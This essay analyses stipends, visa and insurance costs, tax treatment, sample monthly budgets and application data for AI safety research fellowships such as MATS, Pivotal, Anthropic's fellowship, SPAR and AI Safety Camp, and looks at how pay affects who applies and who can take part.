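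"Visa support" can mean advice, formal sponsorship or payment of the fees. MATS provides J-1 visas for Berkeley but no visa support for London, and fellows on a J-1 cannot attend part-time in Berkeley. GovAI sponsors three-month work visas, but applicants have to stay in the country where they apply while they wait. CBAI accepts international students only if they already have permission to work. A J-1 applicant pays at least $405 in US government fees ($185 for the visa and $220 for the student and visitor tracking system) and may also have to travel to a consulate. An offer should state who pays these fees.

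Fellows can easily overlook health insurance because many had it through a job or university. US rules require J-1 visitors to carry it, but MATS does not list it among its financial support. People who get a British visa of up to six months from abroad don't pay the country's health surcharge, but hospitals can bill them for treatment. The Loeb Fellowship tells fellows that it does not cover health insurance or child care. AI safety programs that don't cover them should also say so, since an American who leaves a job to join may need to buy a policy within weeks.

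### Bills at home and late reimbursement

Fellows may not want to give up an apartment for a twelve-week program, but if they leave it empty, they still pay the rent. Programs rarely cover that rent, but they can reduce it by making offers earlier, so that fellows have time to find a subtenant or end a lease. GovAI plans to notify applicants in October for a fellowship that starts on January 18. MATS sends offers in early to mid-November for a January 19 start, which gives fellows at least nine weeks. For its summer 2026 cohort, Pivotal promised decisions by May 22 and started 38 days later, on June 29. A fellow with a two-month notice period would have owed rent in both places for the first few weeks, even if they gave notice on the day of the offer.

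Timing also matters for costs that a program covers. MATS has reimbursed fellows for travel, so they had to buy the ticket first. Fellows moving to London need more upfront. A tenant renting a room at £1,200 a month may need £2,585 before moving in, for the first month's rent and a deposit of £1,385, the legal maximum of five weeks' rent. Pivotal's £2,000 would cover most of that if it arrived beforehand. If it arrived with the last stipend payment, a fellow without savings would have to borrow the money or decline their place in the program.

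Organizers can fix this cheaply by booking flights themselves and paying the allowance and the first part of the stipend before arrival. The main risk is that someone takes the money and does not come. If Pivotal advanced £3,000 to each of the roughly 25 fellows in a cohort and one kept the money without coming, the loss would average about £120 per fellow.

Conditions on payment can also shift risk to fellows. For Winter 2023–24, AI Safety Support offered the MATS stipends as grants to scholars who completed the program. Taken literally, this meant that a scholar who left because of illness in the ninth week of ten would have received nothing. MATS now says that fellows who take part for fewer weeks or hours receive a proportional stipend, which is fairer and easier to plan around.

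### Grant, contract or wage

A payment called a "stipend" may be a grant for the fellow's own research, a fee for self-employed work, or a wage. In both the United States and Britain, how it is taxed and what rights come with it depend mostly on what the fellow does and what the payer gets in return.

MATS tells participants to regard its payments as private grants from a nonprofit for independent research and an educational program. GovAI's London fellows receive a £12,000 "salary" for three months, though they choose their own research topics. Anthropic described its fellows as not officially employed, but they choose among project ideas that mentors "pitch" in line with the company's research priorities. Despite the labels, Anthropic's arrangement looks closer to employment than GovAI's.

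A funder can also pay wages without becoming the employer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Corps* (2026) describes a year-long program that will place 1,000 early-career fellows at American nonprofits. Anthropic funds the program, and the education nonprofit CodePath is the fellows' official employer. Small programs can get the same service from a payroll firm for a fee plus the employer's taxes.

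#### Tax in the United States

A fellowship grant is free of US income tax only if the recipient is studying for a degree, and only for the part spent on tuition and required fees, books and equipment. Money for living costs is taxable. An American on a grant usually receives the full amount and has to set aside money for tax, which is often paid quarterly. Fellows who have only had payroll jobs may not expect this.

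A true grant carries no Social Security or Medicare tax. If the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) decides that the fellow was self-employed, the fellow owes an additional 15.3 percent on about 92 percent of the money, or $2,713 on the $19,200 that MATS pays. An employee would pay 7.65 percent of a wage, and the employer would pay the same amount.

Foreign fellows face different tax rules. MATS says that participants may owe tax in the country where they are tax residents, but a foreign fellow in Berkeley can also owe US tax. A nonprofit that pays a grant to a J-1 visitor generally has to withhold 14 percent, unless a tax treaty reduces the rate. Most of these visitors also can't claim the standard deduction, which exempts the first $16,100 of an American's income from tax in 2026. The withholding on $19,200 is $2,688, and the fellow can't recover any overpayment until they file a tax return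 the next year.

In-kind support can be taxable too. US tax rules treat room and board as part of a fellowship, and the Loeb Fellowship tells its fellows that even their travel grants are taxable income. A fellow can therefore owe tax on a free room without receiving any cash to cover it. Organizers should get tax advice before they promise fellows that a benefit is free.

#### Tax in Britain

Britain exempts scholarships from income tax for people in full-time education at a university, college, school or similar institution. A research program in an independent office may not qualify. If the money is taxable, the first £12,570 of a person's income in a tax year is free of income tax, and most income above that is taxed at 20 percent. A student with no other income could owe no income tax on Pivotal's whole £8,000 package, while a fellow who had already earned £30,000 that year could owe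 £1,600.

GovAI pays £12,000 for 12 weeks and ERA's *About the Fellowship* lists £10,000 for ten weeks, so both stipends come to £1,000 a week. A fellow would keep less of that as a wage than as a grant, because wages are subject to National Insurance, Britain's social insurance contribution. It applies to each pay period separately, so a GovAI fellow on an ordinary payroll would pay about £700 over the 12 weeks even if their yearly income were too low for income tax. GovAI would owe roughly another £1,600, before any relief for small employers. The fellow would also build up about 1.3 weeks of paid holiday and might qualify for sick pay. If ERA's stipend is a true grant, its fellows pay no National Insurance on it but don't get those rights.

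#### Benefits and the minimum wage

Fellows who receive public benefits can lose some or all of them, on top of any tax they owe. In Britain, Universal Credit falls by 55 pence for each pound of take-home earnings above any work allowance. Entitlement ends if a claimant has more than £16,000 in savings or, in most cases, stays abroad for more than a month. A British claimant who goes to Berkeley for 12 weeks could therefore lose help with the rent at home. In California, a single adult generally qualifies for free state health coverage only with an income below about $1,800 a month, far less than MATS pays. A US grant also doesn't count toward unemployment insurance or Social Security.

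Minimum-wage law covers a fellow only if they count as a worker. American courts and the Department of Labor look at who benefits most from an internship, considering, for example, whether it resembles education and whether the intern displaces paid staff. In Britain, anyone who counts as a worker is entitled to the minimum wage, even if they have signed a waiver. There is an exemption for charity volunteers who receive only expenses and limited support in kind, so a charity that adds a small cash stipend to a full-time volunteer role can bring that role under the minimum wage.

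Most full-time programs pay more than the minimum wage, so whether it legally applies to them has little practical effect. Pivotal's £6,000 stipend works out at £16.67 an hour for a 40-hour week, above the British adult minimum of £12.71 from April 2026. It would fall below that minimum only for someone working more than 52 hours a week. CBAI paid $8,000 for ten weeks in spring 2026, or $20 an hour, and the Massachusetts minimum is $15. Programs with lower stipends can't simply count benefits toward the minimum. In Britain, meals and flights don't count, and accommodation counts only up to about £11 a day.

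### One rate or one per country

Anthropic probably set its British and Canadian stipends about a fifth below its American one on purpose. At $1.33 to the pound and C$1.40 to the dollar, the two lower stipends are worth almost exactly the same, which suggests that the company reduced both by the same 20 percent.

Anthropic pays senior residents about the same in London as in America. The British version of its residency pays £265,000 to £375,000 a year, according to Jobmeerkat's *Anthropic Research Resident* (2026). At $1.32 to $1.33 to the pound, that matches the American range of $350,000 to $500,000.

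Anthropic may now have dropped the discount for some fellows as well. A November 2026 repost of an Anthropic listing for the fellowship's economics and policy track gives weekly rates of $4,615 (equivalent to $240,000 a year), £3,440, C$6,470 and €4,110. The American rate is 20 percent higher than before, the British rate 49 percent and the Canadian rate 50 percent. The new rates in other currencies are close to direct conversions of the American one. In October, WFH.team's *Anthropic Fellows Program, The Anthropic Institute (Economics & Policy)* still showed the old rates for the same track and January 2027 start. The later repost is probably right, since a job board has little reason to invent four precise figures, but it doesn't show that rates have changed for other tracks.

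The case for local rates is that salaries and living costs differ, so a program can attract equally good people for less in some places. If British stipends are 20 percent lower than American ones, the money for four American fellows pays for five British ones. A single rate may also be far above what comparable local jobs pay, which again means paying people more than they needed in order to come.

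National rates are a crude way to adjust for living costs, however. Anthropic's remote fellows can live anywhere in the three countries, so under the old rates someone in a cheap town in Ohio received $3,850 while someone renting in London received the equivalent of $3,072. The gap between fixed stipends also changes with the exchange rate. The British stipend would be worth 25 percent less than the American one at $1.25 to the pound and 19 percent less at $1.35, even if the work and the rent stayed the same. Fellows who work together online will compare their pay, and it is awkward to tell someone doing the same research that they receive less because salaries are lower where they live.

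Programs that provide housing can avoid most of this. MATS advertises one stipend for Berkeley and London and houses fellows in both cities, so they don't pay for housing, the largest local cost. The remaining difference is the exchange rate, which affects London fellows if they are paid in dollars. GovAI sets a different stipend for each city, paying $21,000 for its three-month fellowship in Washington, according to Opportunities for Youth (2026), and £12,000 (about $16,000) in London. Only the London package includes a work visa, so the cash difference overstates the gap for foreign applicants.

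If a cash-only program requires people to live in a particular city, rents there are a better basis for the stipend than national salaries. For a remote program, one rate or a few broad bands will be easier to defend.

### Three monthly budgets

Each budget below is for a single person with no children and no rent to pay at home. The Pivotal fellow lives in Britain and moves to London, and the other two are Americans who move to Berkeley. The Pivotal fellow has £30,000 of other taxable income in the same year, and the Americans have $40,000 each. All three receive their stipends as taxable grants without social insurance contributions. Amounts are per calendar month, with weekly stipends multiplied by 52 and divided by 12.

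The rents include utilities and are round-number assumptions rather than market averages. They are £1,200 for a furnished room in a shared London flat and $2,500 for a small furnished apartment in Berkeley. The Pivotal and MATS fellows eat lunch and dinner at the program on weekdays, while the Anthropic fellow buys all meals. Both Americans pay $400 for health insurance, although Anthropic's benefits might reduce that. The Anthropic fellow's $400 round trip is spread over four months.

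The Pivotal fellow pays 20 percent tax, including on the housing allowance. The Americans pay about 17 percent on the MATS stipend and 25 percent on Anthropic's, based on 2026 federal rates and approximate California rates. The MATS column leaves out any tax on the room and meals.

| Per month | Pivotal, London | MATS, Berkeley | Anthropic, Berkeley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stipend | £2,889 | $6,933 | $16,683 |
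| Housing allowance | £963 | – | – |
| Income tax | −£770 | −$1,179 | −$4,171 |
| Rent and utilities | −£1,200 | Provided | −$2,500 |
| Food bought by the fellow | −£200 | −$250 | −$900 |
| Local transport | −£150 | −$100 | −$100 |
| Travel to the program | Covered | Covered | −$100 |
| Health insurance | – | −$400 | −$400 |
| Phone, leisure and other | −£300 | −$500 | −$500 |
| **Left over** | **£1,232** | **$4,504** | **$8,012** |

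Anthropic's stipend is 2.4 times that of MATS, a difference of $9,750 a month. After tax and living costs, an Anthropic fellow has only 1.8 times as much left as a MATS fellow, a difference of about $3,500. A cash-only program in Berkeley would have to pay roughly $11,300 a month, assuming 20 percent tax, to leave a renter as well off as a MATS fellow. The room, meals and flights that MATS provides are therefore worth about $4,300 a month in extra stipend, or about $3,100 if the renter took a $1,500 room instead of an apartment.

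Over the whole program, the Anthropic fellow saves about $32,000, the MATS fellow $12,500 and the Pivotal fellow £2,600. At Anthropic's higher rate of $4,615, its fellow would have about $10,300 left each month.

The Pivotal budget leaves the least money to spare. A fellow who owes more than £1,232 a month at home runs a deficit, and one who owes £700 has £532 left. A fellow who already lives in London and pays the same £1,200 rent gets no housing allowance and has only £461. Pivotal pays senior fellows £8,000 instead of £6,000, which adds about £770 a month after tax.

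Tax status changes the results almost as much as rent does. If the stipend were each fellow's only income that year, the Pivotal fellow would owe no income tax and have about £2,000 left, while the MATS fellow would have about $5,600 and the Anthropic fellow $10,200. If the IRS treated the Anthropic fellow as self-employed, the fellow would owe about $2,360 a month in additional tax before a partial deduction, nearly as much as the apartment's rent. For the MATS fellow, tax on a room valued at $2,500 would be $425 a month.

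## Running a program with little or no pay

The fellows in those three budgets work full-time and need a stipend to live on. Part-time remote programs can attract enough participants without stipends, because participants keep their usual income and don't have to move.

The part-time schedule matters more here than the remote format. AE Studio's *AIAF Fellowship 2026* describes a fully remote but full-time program that pays $12,000 for eight weeks. That is $1,500 a week, close to what MATS pays in Berkeley.

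*Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* lists five part-time, unpaid research programs. It warns that participants will probably need several rounds to get a strong result, preferably a paper at a leading machine learning conference. Three 13-week rounds at ten hours a week add up to 390 unpaid hours, or nearly ten weeks of full-time work.

### SPAR's volunteer model

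SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is the largest of the five. Kairos, the nonprofit that runs it, reports 80 projects and 309 participants for autumn 2025. For spring 2026, SPAR offered more than 130 projects, which would mean about 500 participants if teams stayed the same size. Participants choose projects that take 5 to 20 hours a week for three months.

SPAR, which called itself a "volunteer research program" in 2025, pays neither mentors nor participants, though it funds some compute. Mentors give 2 to 10 hours a week in return for help with their projects and practice supervising people. Participants get research experience and often authorship of a paper. In one year, SPAR also gave out $7,000 in prizes for the best posters and talks, but prizes awarded after the work is done can't help anyone afford to take part.

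Stipends would make the program much more expensive. If the 309 participants had each worked ten hours a week for 13 weeks, paying them MATS's current $40 an hour would have cost about $1.6 million for a single round. Even $10 an hour would have cost about $400,000.

SPAR doesn't need stipends to attract enough people. According to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, the program accepted 13 percent of people who applied to one or two projects in autumn 2025, 20 percent of those who applied to three to five, and 33 percent of those who applied to six to ten. This may be partly because keener or better-prepared people apply to more projects. One project received 249 applications and another received five. These numbers don't include people who never applied because they couldn't spare the time.

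### AI Safety Camp's four budgets

AI Safety Camp has a similar format but pays some participants when it can. A project lead proposes a topic, recruits a team and works on the project with them. Many leads are early in their own careers, so the camp depends less than SPAR does on established researchers who can donate their time.

In *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, Remmelt Ellen, one of the camp's organizers, offered donors four budgets for the 2026 program. Each budget also drew on about $21,000 left over from earlier camps.

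| Donations | Projects | What the money pays for | Cost of each added project |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 10 | $18,000 for each of two organizers, who support projects without running a full camp | – |
| $40,000 | 25 | $30,500 for each of two organizers, who run a full camp | $1,667 |
| $70,000 | 35 | A third organizer | $3,000 |
| $300,000 | 40 | Stipends | $46,000 |

Stipends take up $230,000, or 77 percent, of the largest budget. At the camp's rates of $1,500 per lead and $1,000 per team member, plus 9 percent in administrative fees, that would pay 40 leads and 150 team members. Ellen expected stipends to reduce the organizers' workload enough to fit in five more projects. That works out to $46,000 per extra project, which is very expensive, so the case for the last $230,000 depends on what stipends would do for people in the other 35 projects.

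Donors gave $45,115, a little more than the second budget required. Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)* lists 27 projects, also close to the number in the second budget.

AI Safety Camp had made a similar appeal for its 2025 program, asking for $58,000 to run without stipends or $313,000 to run with them, of which $185,000 was for stipends. The cheaper version also cut organizers' hours, so teams would have had no continuous support once their projects began.

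Both appeals fund organizers before participants. In 2024 the camp had to do the opposite, because it had $99,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had earmarked for stipends and nothing for salaries. The two organizers ran the program as volunteers. They later found money for back pay, but they cited exhaustion from running operations as one reason for wanting a third staff member.

In a comment on Ellen's appeal, former project lead Tristan Williams wrote that there was "reasonable doubt" about stipends but that the camp should obviously get the money to pay its organizers. That seems right for a program this cheap, since participants can benefit from a well-run camp without a stipend, but only if someone has time to run it.

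A funder who wants to support participants should therefore check that salaries are covered first, or give money that organizers can spend on either salaries or stipends. Narrower restrictions create more work. In AI Safety Camp's discussion of the appeal, one organizer told a potential donor that earmarking stipends for particular research areas would be an administrative burden, but was open to it if more people could be paid. AI Safety Camp later accepted donations for specific areas, with a minimum of $5,000 to justify the overhead.

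### Who gets paid when money is short

The camp's stipends are on request. For years when it can't pay everyone who asks, Ellen gave this order:

1. Project leads
2. Team members in low-income countries
3. All other team members

Ellen did not explain the order, but there are good reasons for it. A team can often continue after losing a member, while a project may end if its lead quits. And $1,000 buys much more research time in Dhaka than in Boston.

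Country is still a crude measure of need. A student in Boston who works evening shifts is in the last group, even after telling the camp that a stipend would help. An organizer could instead ask people in that group what paid work they would give up, and pay those who would gain the most time. The organizer should ask after teams are chosen, because leads at AI Safety Camp select their own teams, and applicants may not admit that they need money if they think a lead will see the answer.

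For the 2025 camp, Ellen estimated that stipends would cost up to $36,000 for leads, $28,000 for team members in low-income countries and $78,000 for other team members. Before fees, $36,000 pays for 24 leads, and the camp had 32 projects, so perhaps a quarter of the leads did not ask for a stipend. Leaving out the other team members saved much more, because their stipends made up 55 percent of the estimate.

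AI Safety Camp spent $189,000 on its 2025 program. Of that, $76,000, or 40 percent, went to stipends for leads and people in low-income countries, and most of the rest went to salaries. The stipend spending was $12,000 more than Ellen's maximum for those two groups, and administrative fees would explain only about half of the difference.

In its call for 2026 project leads, AI Safety Camp said it had no money for stipends. If it received a grant in time, it would pay stipends only to participants in low-income countries, so project leads elsewhere no longer had priority. It later planned to use matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund for those stipends, team expenses and a $10,000 salary raise. For the 12th camp, it asked for up to $126,000 to cover salaries and project support, including up to $1,000 per project for tools and compute. That budget doesn't list participant stipends.

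#### The hourly rate

In 2025, AI Safety Camp required leads to work at least ten hours a week from January 13 to April 25. That is at least 150 hours over 15 weeks, so a $1,500 stipend came to at most $10 an hour, or $400 for a 40-hour week. MATS now pays four times that rate and also provides housing.

In an earlier year, AI Safety Camp expected team members to work at least five hours a week. At that minimum, a $1,000 stipend over 15 weeks would come to $13.33 an hour. The Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker lists ten hours a week for everyone in the 2026 camp, so the same stipend over that year's 14 weeks would come to $7.14 an hour.

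These rates are too low to compete with a job, but a part-time stipend doesn't need to. A $1,500 stipend gave a lead $100 a week, perhaps enough to give up a weekend shift or some paid tutoring. Organizers should judge a stipend of this size by how much paid work it lets people drop. By that measure, a flat amount is least useful to those who put in the most hours.

### Stipends as a commitment device

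Ellen's reasons for paying participants were that stipends "act as a commitment device" and let young researchers concentrate on research without taking side jobs.

A commitment device is an arrangement that penalizes people for abandoning a plan. A stipend works this way only if people lose money by quitting. If the camp paid a lead $1,500 on the first day, the lead might feel obliged to continue but would lose no money by quitting. Three monthly payments of $500 would give the lead a reason to stay each month. Paying the whole amount at the end would create the strongest incentive, but someone who fell ill in the last week would get nothing, as could have happened under the early MATS grant terms.

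The experience of Chris Leong, who led a project on AI advisors, fits Ellen's second reason better than the first. In a comment on the appeal, Leong wrote that the stipend reduced financial stress and made it easier to focus, but credited the weekly meetings, not the money, with providing accountability. This is only one person's account, but it suggests organizers should try cheaper ways to keep people committed before relying on stipends. SPAR, for example, requires midterm and final reports from its unpaid teams.

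A stipend could still pay for itself if it meant that many more people finished. Suppose a program spends k on each participant before stipends and a share c₀ of them finish. With a stipend of s, the share rises to c₁. The stipend lowers the cost per finisher only if

c₁ / c₀ > 1 + s / k

AI Safety Camp spent $113,000 on everything except stipends in 2025, or about $750 per participant if it had 150 participants. A $1,000 stipend would then have to multiply the completion rate by 2.3 to avoid raising the cost per participant who finishes, so even an increase from 50 to 100 percent would not be enough. At a residential program that spends $25,800 per fellow on other costs, an extra $1,000 per fellow would pay for itself if it raised completion from 90 to 94 percent.

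Paying people to stay therefore saves the least money in cheap programs. But the formula leaves out the hours that teammates and mentors lose when someone quits, which can matter more than the organizer's own costs. If one person leaves a team of four, the others may be unable to finish the project.

### What a new researcher costs

Most donors care more about how many participants go on to work in AI safety than about how many finish the program. AI Safety Camp commissioned Arb Research, a consultancy, to survey and interview its alumni. Arb's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024) put the cost at roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher.

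Arb used its survey and alumni's later careers to estimate that 5 to 10 percent of participants had become AI safety researchers and would not otherwise have joined the field. It then compared that share with the camp's spending. The result is similar with the 2025 accounts. The camp spent $1,260 on each of its 150 participants, or $12,600 to $25,200 per new researcher, assuming Arb's percentages.

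The hardest part of the estimate is working out who would have joined anyway. Alumni can only guess, and those who liked the camp may give it too much credit. Some of its strongest supporters credit it mainly with saving them time. In comments on Ellen's appeal, Ariel Gil estimated that getting into full-time work in the field would have taken at least a year longer without the camp, and JJ Hepburn put the gain at 18 months or more. Lucius Bushnaq also thought a delay of a year or more was likely, but considered it plausible that he would never have joined. Starting a career a year earlier is valuable, but much less so than adding a whole career.

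Arb's figure also leaves out what other funders spent on the same people. An alumnus who later attends MATS or lives on a research grant costs far more than $30,000 to train. On the benefit side, the figure doesn't separately count the research that teams produced or the ten organizations that, by Ellen's count, alumni later founded.

The largest omission is participants' own time. Ten hours a week for 14 weeks is 140 hours, worth $2,800 at $20 an hour, which is more than twice what the camp spent per person. If 5 to 10 percent of participants become new researchers, participants' unpaid time comes to $28,000 to $56,000 per new researcher. Participants get some of this back in skills and contacts, but unpaid programs look cheap partly because participants bear most of the cost.

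For the same reason, stipends make a program look less efficient than it is. Without its $76,000 in stipends, the 2025 camp would have cost 40 percent less per new researcher if the same people had taken part and done equally well. Most of that saving would have been a cost shifted to the participants. A funder who compares paid and unpaid programs should count the participants' time in both.

### Charging participants

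A program can also charge participants instead of paying them. Futurism reports that Algoverse, an online AI research program for high school and college students, charges $3,325 for 12 weeks and expects participants to submit their work to AI conferences. Algoverse also has an AI safety fellowship, which is free because philanthropic funders pay for it.

The *Roadmap* includes only the provider's free fellowship, but one reader objected even to that. They called the provider's main program "pay-to-play" and compared it to the college admissions industry, with research papers as the new credential. Another commenter asked whether doubts about one program should extend to everything the provider runs.

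Algoverse's founder, Kevin Zhu, claimed to have published 113 AI papers in a year, many of them with the program's students. Futurism reports that Hany Farid, who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, criticized that number and said he couldn't carefully read 100 technical papers in a year.

In response to the *Roadmap* comments, Algoverse's founder said that tuition pays for mentorship, advice and compute, much as it does in a master's program. The founder argued that many students can't get into a university lab because they are still in high school, attend a less prestigious university or lack the right contacts. Algoverse charges less than some competitors, offers financial aid and has helped students from Egypt, Nepal and Ethiopia. The founder also said that conferences hold Algoverse's papers to the same standard as other papers, and that they are a "rounding error" in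 the recent flood of submissions.

A commenter disputed the last point after counting the founder as a co-author on 10 of the 223 papers (4.5 percent) at a 2025 workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. Both claims could be right, since a program can supply a tiny share of all submissions and still be prominent at one workshop.

The access argument is reasonable for high school students, whom SPAR does not list among the people it accepts, but weaker for undergraduates, who can apply to SPAR for free. Financial aid helps, but the founder acknowledged not knowing how best to measure the program's effect across income groups.

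Tuition also changes the organizer's incentives. A program that pays stipends spends more with each person it admits, so it has a reason to be selective. If tuition is higher than the cost of teaching another student, the organizer earns more by admitting more people, and students who have paid $3,325 will want a paper in return. Both pressures favor producing many papers quickly. An AI safety program that needs to charge could reduce these pressures by capping its intake, making admissions decisions before discussing money, and reporting what students do afterward instead of how many papers they publish.

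### When no pay is defensible

An unpaid program is easiest to justify when participants can keep their normal income and still do the work well. Many students and employees can manage this at five to ten hours a week on a flexible schedule. Twenty hours a week is usually too much, because someone with a full-time job would then be working 60 hours. The program should also be short and state the expected hours before people apply.

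Participants should be the main beneficiaries. They should choose the project, get real supervision and receive credit for what they produce. If a mentor would otherwise have to hire somebody for the same work, the role is closer to a job, and the law may treat it as one. Lack of money is a better reason for not paying participants at a volunteer-run camp than at a well-funded organization that pays everyone else.

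Some problems are visible early. Participants miss meetings when they have exams or work deadlines, and leads take over unfinished tasks. Some people accept a place and then withdraw because they have found paid work. Others do one unpaid round after another without getting closer to a paid position. Any program will have a few such cases, but if they are common, the workload is probably too high for people who also have to earn a living.

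Stipend requests are another warning. If Ellen's estimate for the last group in the 2025 camp was accurate, as many as 78 people said that a stipend would help and did not get one. An organizer in that position should first see whether the projects can take fewer hours, which costs nothing. If they can't, even a small fund for the people who would otherwise have to quit will do more good than paying everyone the same amount.

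## How pay shapes who applies and who can take part

Stipends change only some people's decisions, in full-time programs as well as part-time ones.

Some people want to join a program but can't pay their bills for three months without an income. For them, a larger stipend matters a great deal until it covers their living costs, and much less after that. A graduate with $1,000 in savings and a lease at home has to decline an unpaid place, however useful the training would be.

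Other people could afford to take part but would give up a well-paid job to do so. Ryan Kidd of MATS said in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that a junior software engineer who joins a leading AI company might earn around $350,000 a year. That is about $81,000 over twelve weeks, and the $19,200 that MATS will pay in Winter 2027 replaces less than a quarter of it. The latest raise accounts for only 5 percentage points of that share. For an engineer on $120,000, the stipend would replace more than two-thirds of the $27,700 in lost salary, and the engineer would also get a free room. A raise at a nonprofit is therefore more likely to win over people on ordinary salaries than people with offers from AI companies.

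A third group would attend regardless of pay, such as the 35 percent of surveyed MATS alumni who would have taken part for free. More money may let them drop a side job or avoid debt, but it doesn't change whether they attend.

Organizers usually can't tell who would take part only for higher pay, so a raise goes to everyone. Based on MATS's alumni survey, about 15 percent of people, or 18 in a cohort of 120, would turn down $30 an hour but might accept a higher rate. Raising the rate to $40 for the whole cohort costs about $504,000. That is $28,000 for each person persuaded if all 18 accept, and more if fewer do.

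### What fellows gave up

The alternatives that MATS's Winter 2023–24 fellows named show how unevenly the same stipend can affect people. About 15 fellows (24 percent) would otherwise have done alignment research without a mentor, and about 13 (21 percent) would have had a technology job outside alignment. Another eight, seven of them students, would have done alignment research with a mentor.

MATS paid fellows $12,000 for the ten-week program. An engineer on $150,000 a year would have earned $28,800 in that time, so attending cost that engineer $16,800, less the value of the room and meals. A fellow who would otherwise have done unfunded research was $12,000 better off. Up to half the cohort said they would otherwise have done research or taken classes, and most of them probably gave up little or no pay, although some of the researchers may have had grants.

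The fellows' written answers were less clear-cut. One expected to become a research engineer at an AI lab but admitted this might not have been realistic. Another would have joined Astra, which also offers a stipend. Like the alumni survey, this survey missed people who never joined the program, so the 21 percent figure probably understates the share of suitable candidates who had well-paid work.

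### Did pay drive the rise in applications?

The Transformer article *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that applications to MATS rose roughly 20-fold in three years. MATS cut its hourly rate from $50 to $30 over about the same period, so rising pay can't explain the growth.

The 20-fold figure is probably rough. Kidd put the growth in applications at 1.8 times a year in *AI safety undervalues founders* and at 1.4 to 1.7 times a year in the podcast. Over three years, these rates compound to roughly three- to sixfold growth. The 20-fold figure may start from the first open round, in Summer 2022, when MATS accepted a third of its applicants and the pool must have been small.

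An unsigned analysis of MATS's selection data, dated May 2026 and hosted outside the program's own site, gives more detailed numbers. The figures below come from two of its parts, *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* and *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* The share of women is calculated among applicants who stated their gender.

| Cohort | Stipend per hour | Completed applications | Women | Doctoral level |
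|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | $30 | 1,184 | Not collected | 20% |
| Winter 2024–25 | $30 | 878 | 24% | 24% |
| Summer 2025 | $30 | 1,454 | 27% | 27% |
| Winter 2026 | $30 | 1,296 | 29% | 28% |
| Summer 2026 | $31.25 | 2,210 | 31% | 8%, incomplete |

Pay stayed at $30 an hour, but applications fell each winter and recovered each summer, probably because students are free in the summer. The applicant pool grew by 48 percent from one winter to the next without a raise.

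The jump in Summer 2026 may be mostly a change in counting. MATS moved to a central first stage that year, and *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows that 804 of the 2,203 applicants reached the stage at which they chose mentors. Earlier totals appear to cover people who finished every stage. Kidd said that MATS accepted about 7 percent of those people in Summer 2025 but 4.3 percent of everyone who began. Seven percent of the 1,454 people counted for Summer 2025 is about 100, which implies that roughly 2,300 started an application, slightly more than the 2,203 for Summer 2026.

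Several other things raised the totals. MATS nearly doubled its places, from 63 in Winter 2023–24 to the 120 listed on its *Summer 2026* page, which improves everyone's odds. Kidd said in the podcast that MATS had only just started marketing itself, by sponsoring podcasts and the NeurIPS conference. MATS also promoted the summer program on a mailing list for language researchers. AI safety became a popular subject in universities as well.

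Many applications also come from the same people. According to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of the Summer 2026 applicants, or 26 percent, had applied before. People also apply to several programs at once. An applicant who blogs as yeedrag applied to seven, two of them unpaid, and recommended polishing the MATS answers because most other fellowships ask similar questions. Adding up applications across programs therefore greatly overstates how many people want to enter the field.

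Applications also grew at programs without stipends. ARENA received 571 applications for its early summer 2026 bootcamp, up from about 370 for the previous one. Kidd said applications to BlueDot Impact, which runs short introductory courses on AI safety, were growing by 370 percent a year, and attributed this to good marketing.

#### More than 2,000 applications for 32 places

The *Roadmap* reports that Anthropic's fellowship took 32 participants from more than 2,000 applications in the fall of 2025, an acceptance rate of at most 1.6 percent. The fellowship advertised a stipend of $2,100 a week in the summer of 2025, 75 percent more than MATS paid.

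About 2,300 people had started an application for MATS's Summer 2025 program. Anthropic's acceptance rate was lower than MATS's mainly because it had about a third as many places, and Kidd attributed the lower rate to the company's name and its smaller program. Anthropic's program is also a likely route to a job at the company, so it would have attracted many applicants even without the higher stipend. ERA, which pays less, may be just as selective. Yeedrag believed about 1 percent of its applicants received an offer.

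There is also a reason to expect pay to have a weak effect on application numbers. Applying is worthwhile if

p × (s + v − w) > c

where p is the chance of getting in and actually taking the place, c is the cost of applying, and s, v and w are, as before, the stipend, the value of the rest of the program and what the person would earn elsewhere. For somebody with a 5 percent chance, MATS's raise of $4,200 adds only $210 to the left-hand side. Yeedrag spent 22 hours on the MATS application, so the raise would have been worth less than $10 an hour. Once a person has an offer, p is close to one and the full $4,200 counts.

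Pay should therefore affect who accepts an offer more than who applies. But people don't calculate this exactly, and a large advertised stipend can attract attention or make a new program look serious. The MATS data don't rule out such an effect, since applications might have grown even faster at $50 an hour.

### A larger pool and a different pool

More applications help a program only if they include people it would choose over those it already gets. In Summer 2026, MATS mentors ranked 189 applicants as people they would take, and the program made 126 offers. Another thousand applicants with the same mix of skills would have taken a lot of work to review and improved the choice only a little, possibly less than adding ten experienced engineers who had previously ruled themselves out.

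There is some evidence that growth alone has not improved cohorts. According to MATS (2026), the summary of the same unsigned analysis, mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across the four cohorts from Summer 2024 to Winter 2026. Kidd, however, has said that mentor ratings rose consistently. The two accounts may be based on different measures or periods, and mentors could also have become stricter as the field advanced.

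#### Gender, education and age

The applicant pool became more varied while the stipend stayed flat. Women made up 24 percent of applicants who stated their gender in Winter 2024–25 and 31 percent in Summer 2026. Over the four cohorts, about 8 percent of women and the same share of men met the mentors' standard, so the gender gap among fellows comes mainly from who applies. The gender figures for Summer 2026 cover only 62 percent of applicants, so the seven-point rise is less certain than it looks.

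The share of applicants with doctoral-level education rose from 20 to 28 percent between Summer 2024 and Winter 2026, so a flat stipend evidently did not drive them away. The reported drop to 8 percent the next summer is probably an error, because the education categories for that cohort add up to only 75 percent. The analysis's conclusion that the pool is becoming less credentialed also contradicts its own figures for the earlier cohorts.

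Kidd said the median age of MATS fellows was 27, the youngest was 18, and the oldest in a recent cohort was between about 55 and 60. Around 20 percent had no bachelor's degree and 15 percent already had a PhD. With a median age of 27, many fellows have probably had time to save some money, but some probably also have partners, children or leases to consider.

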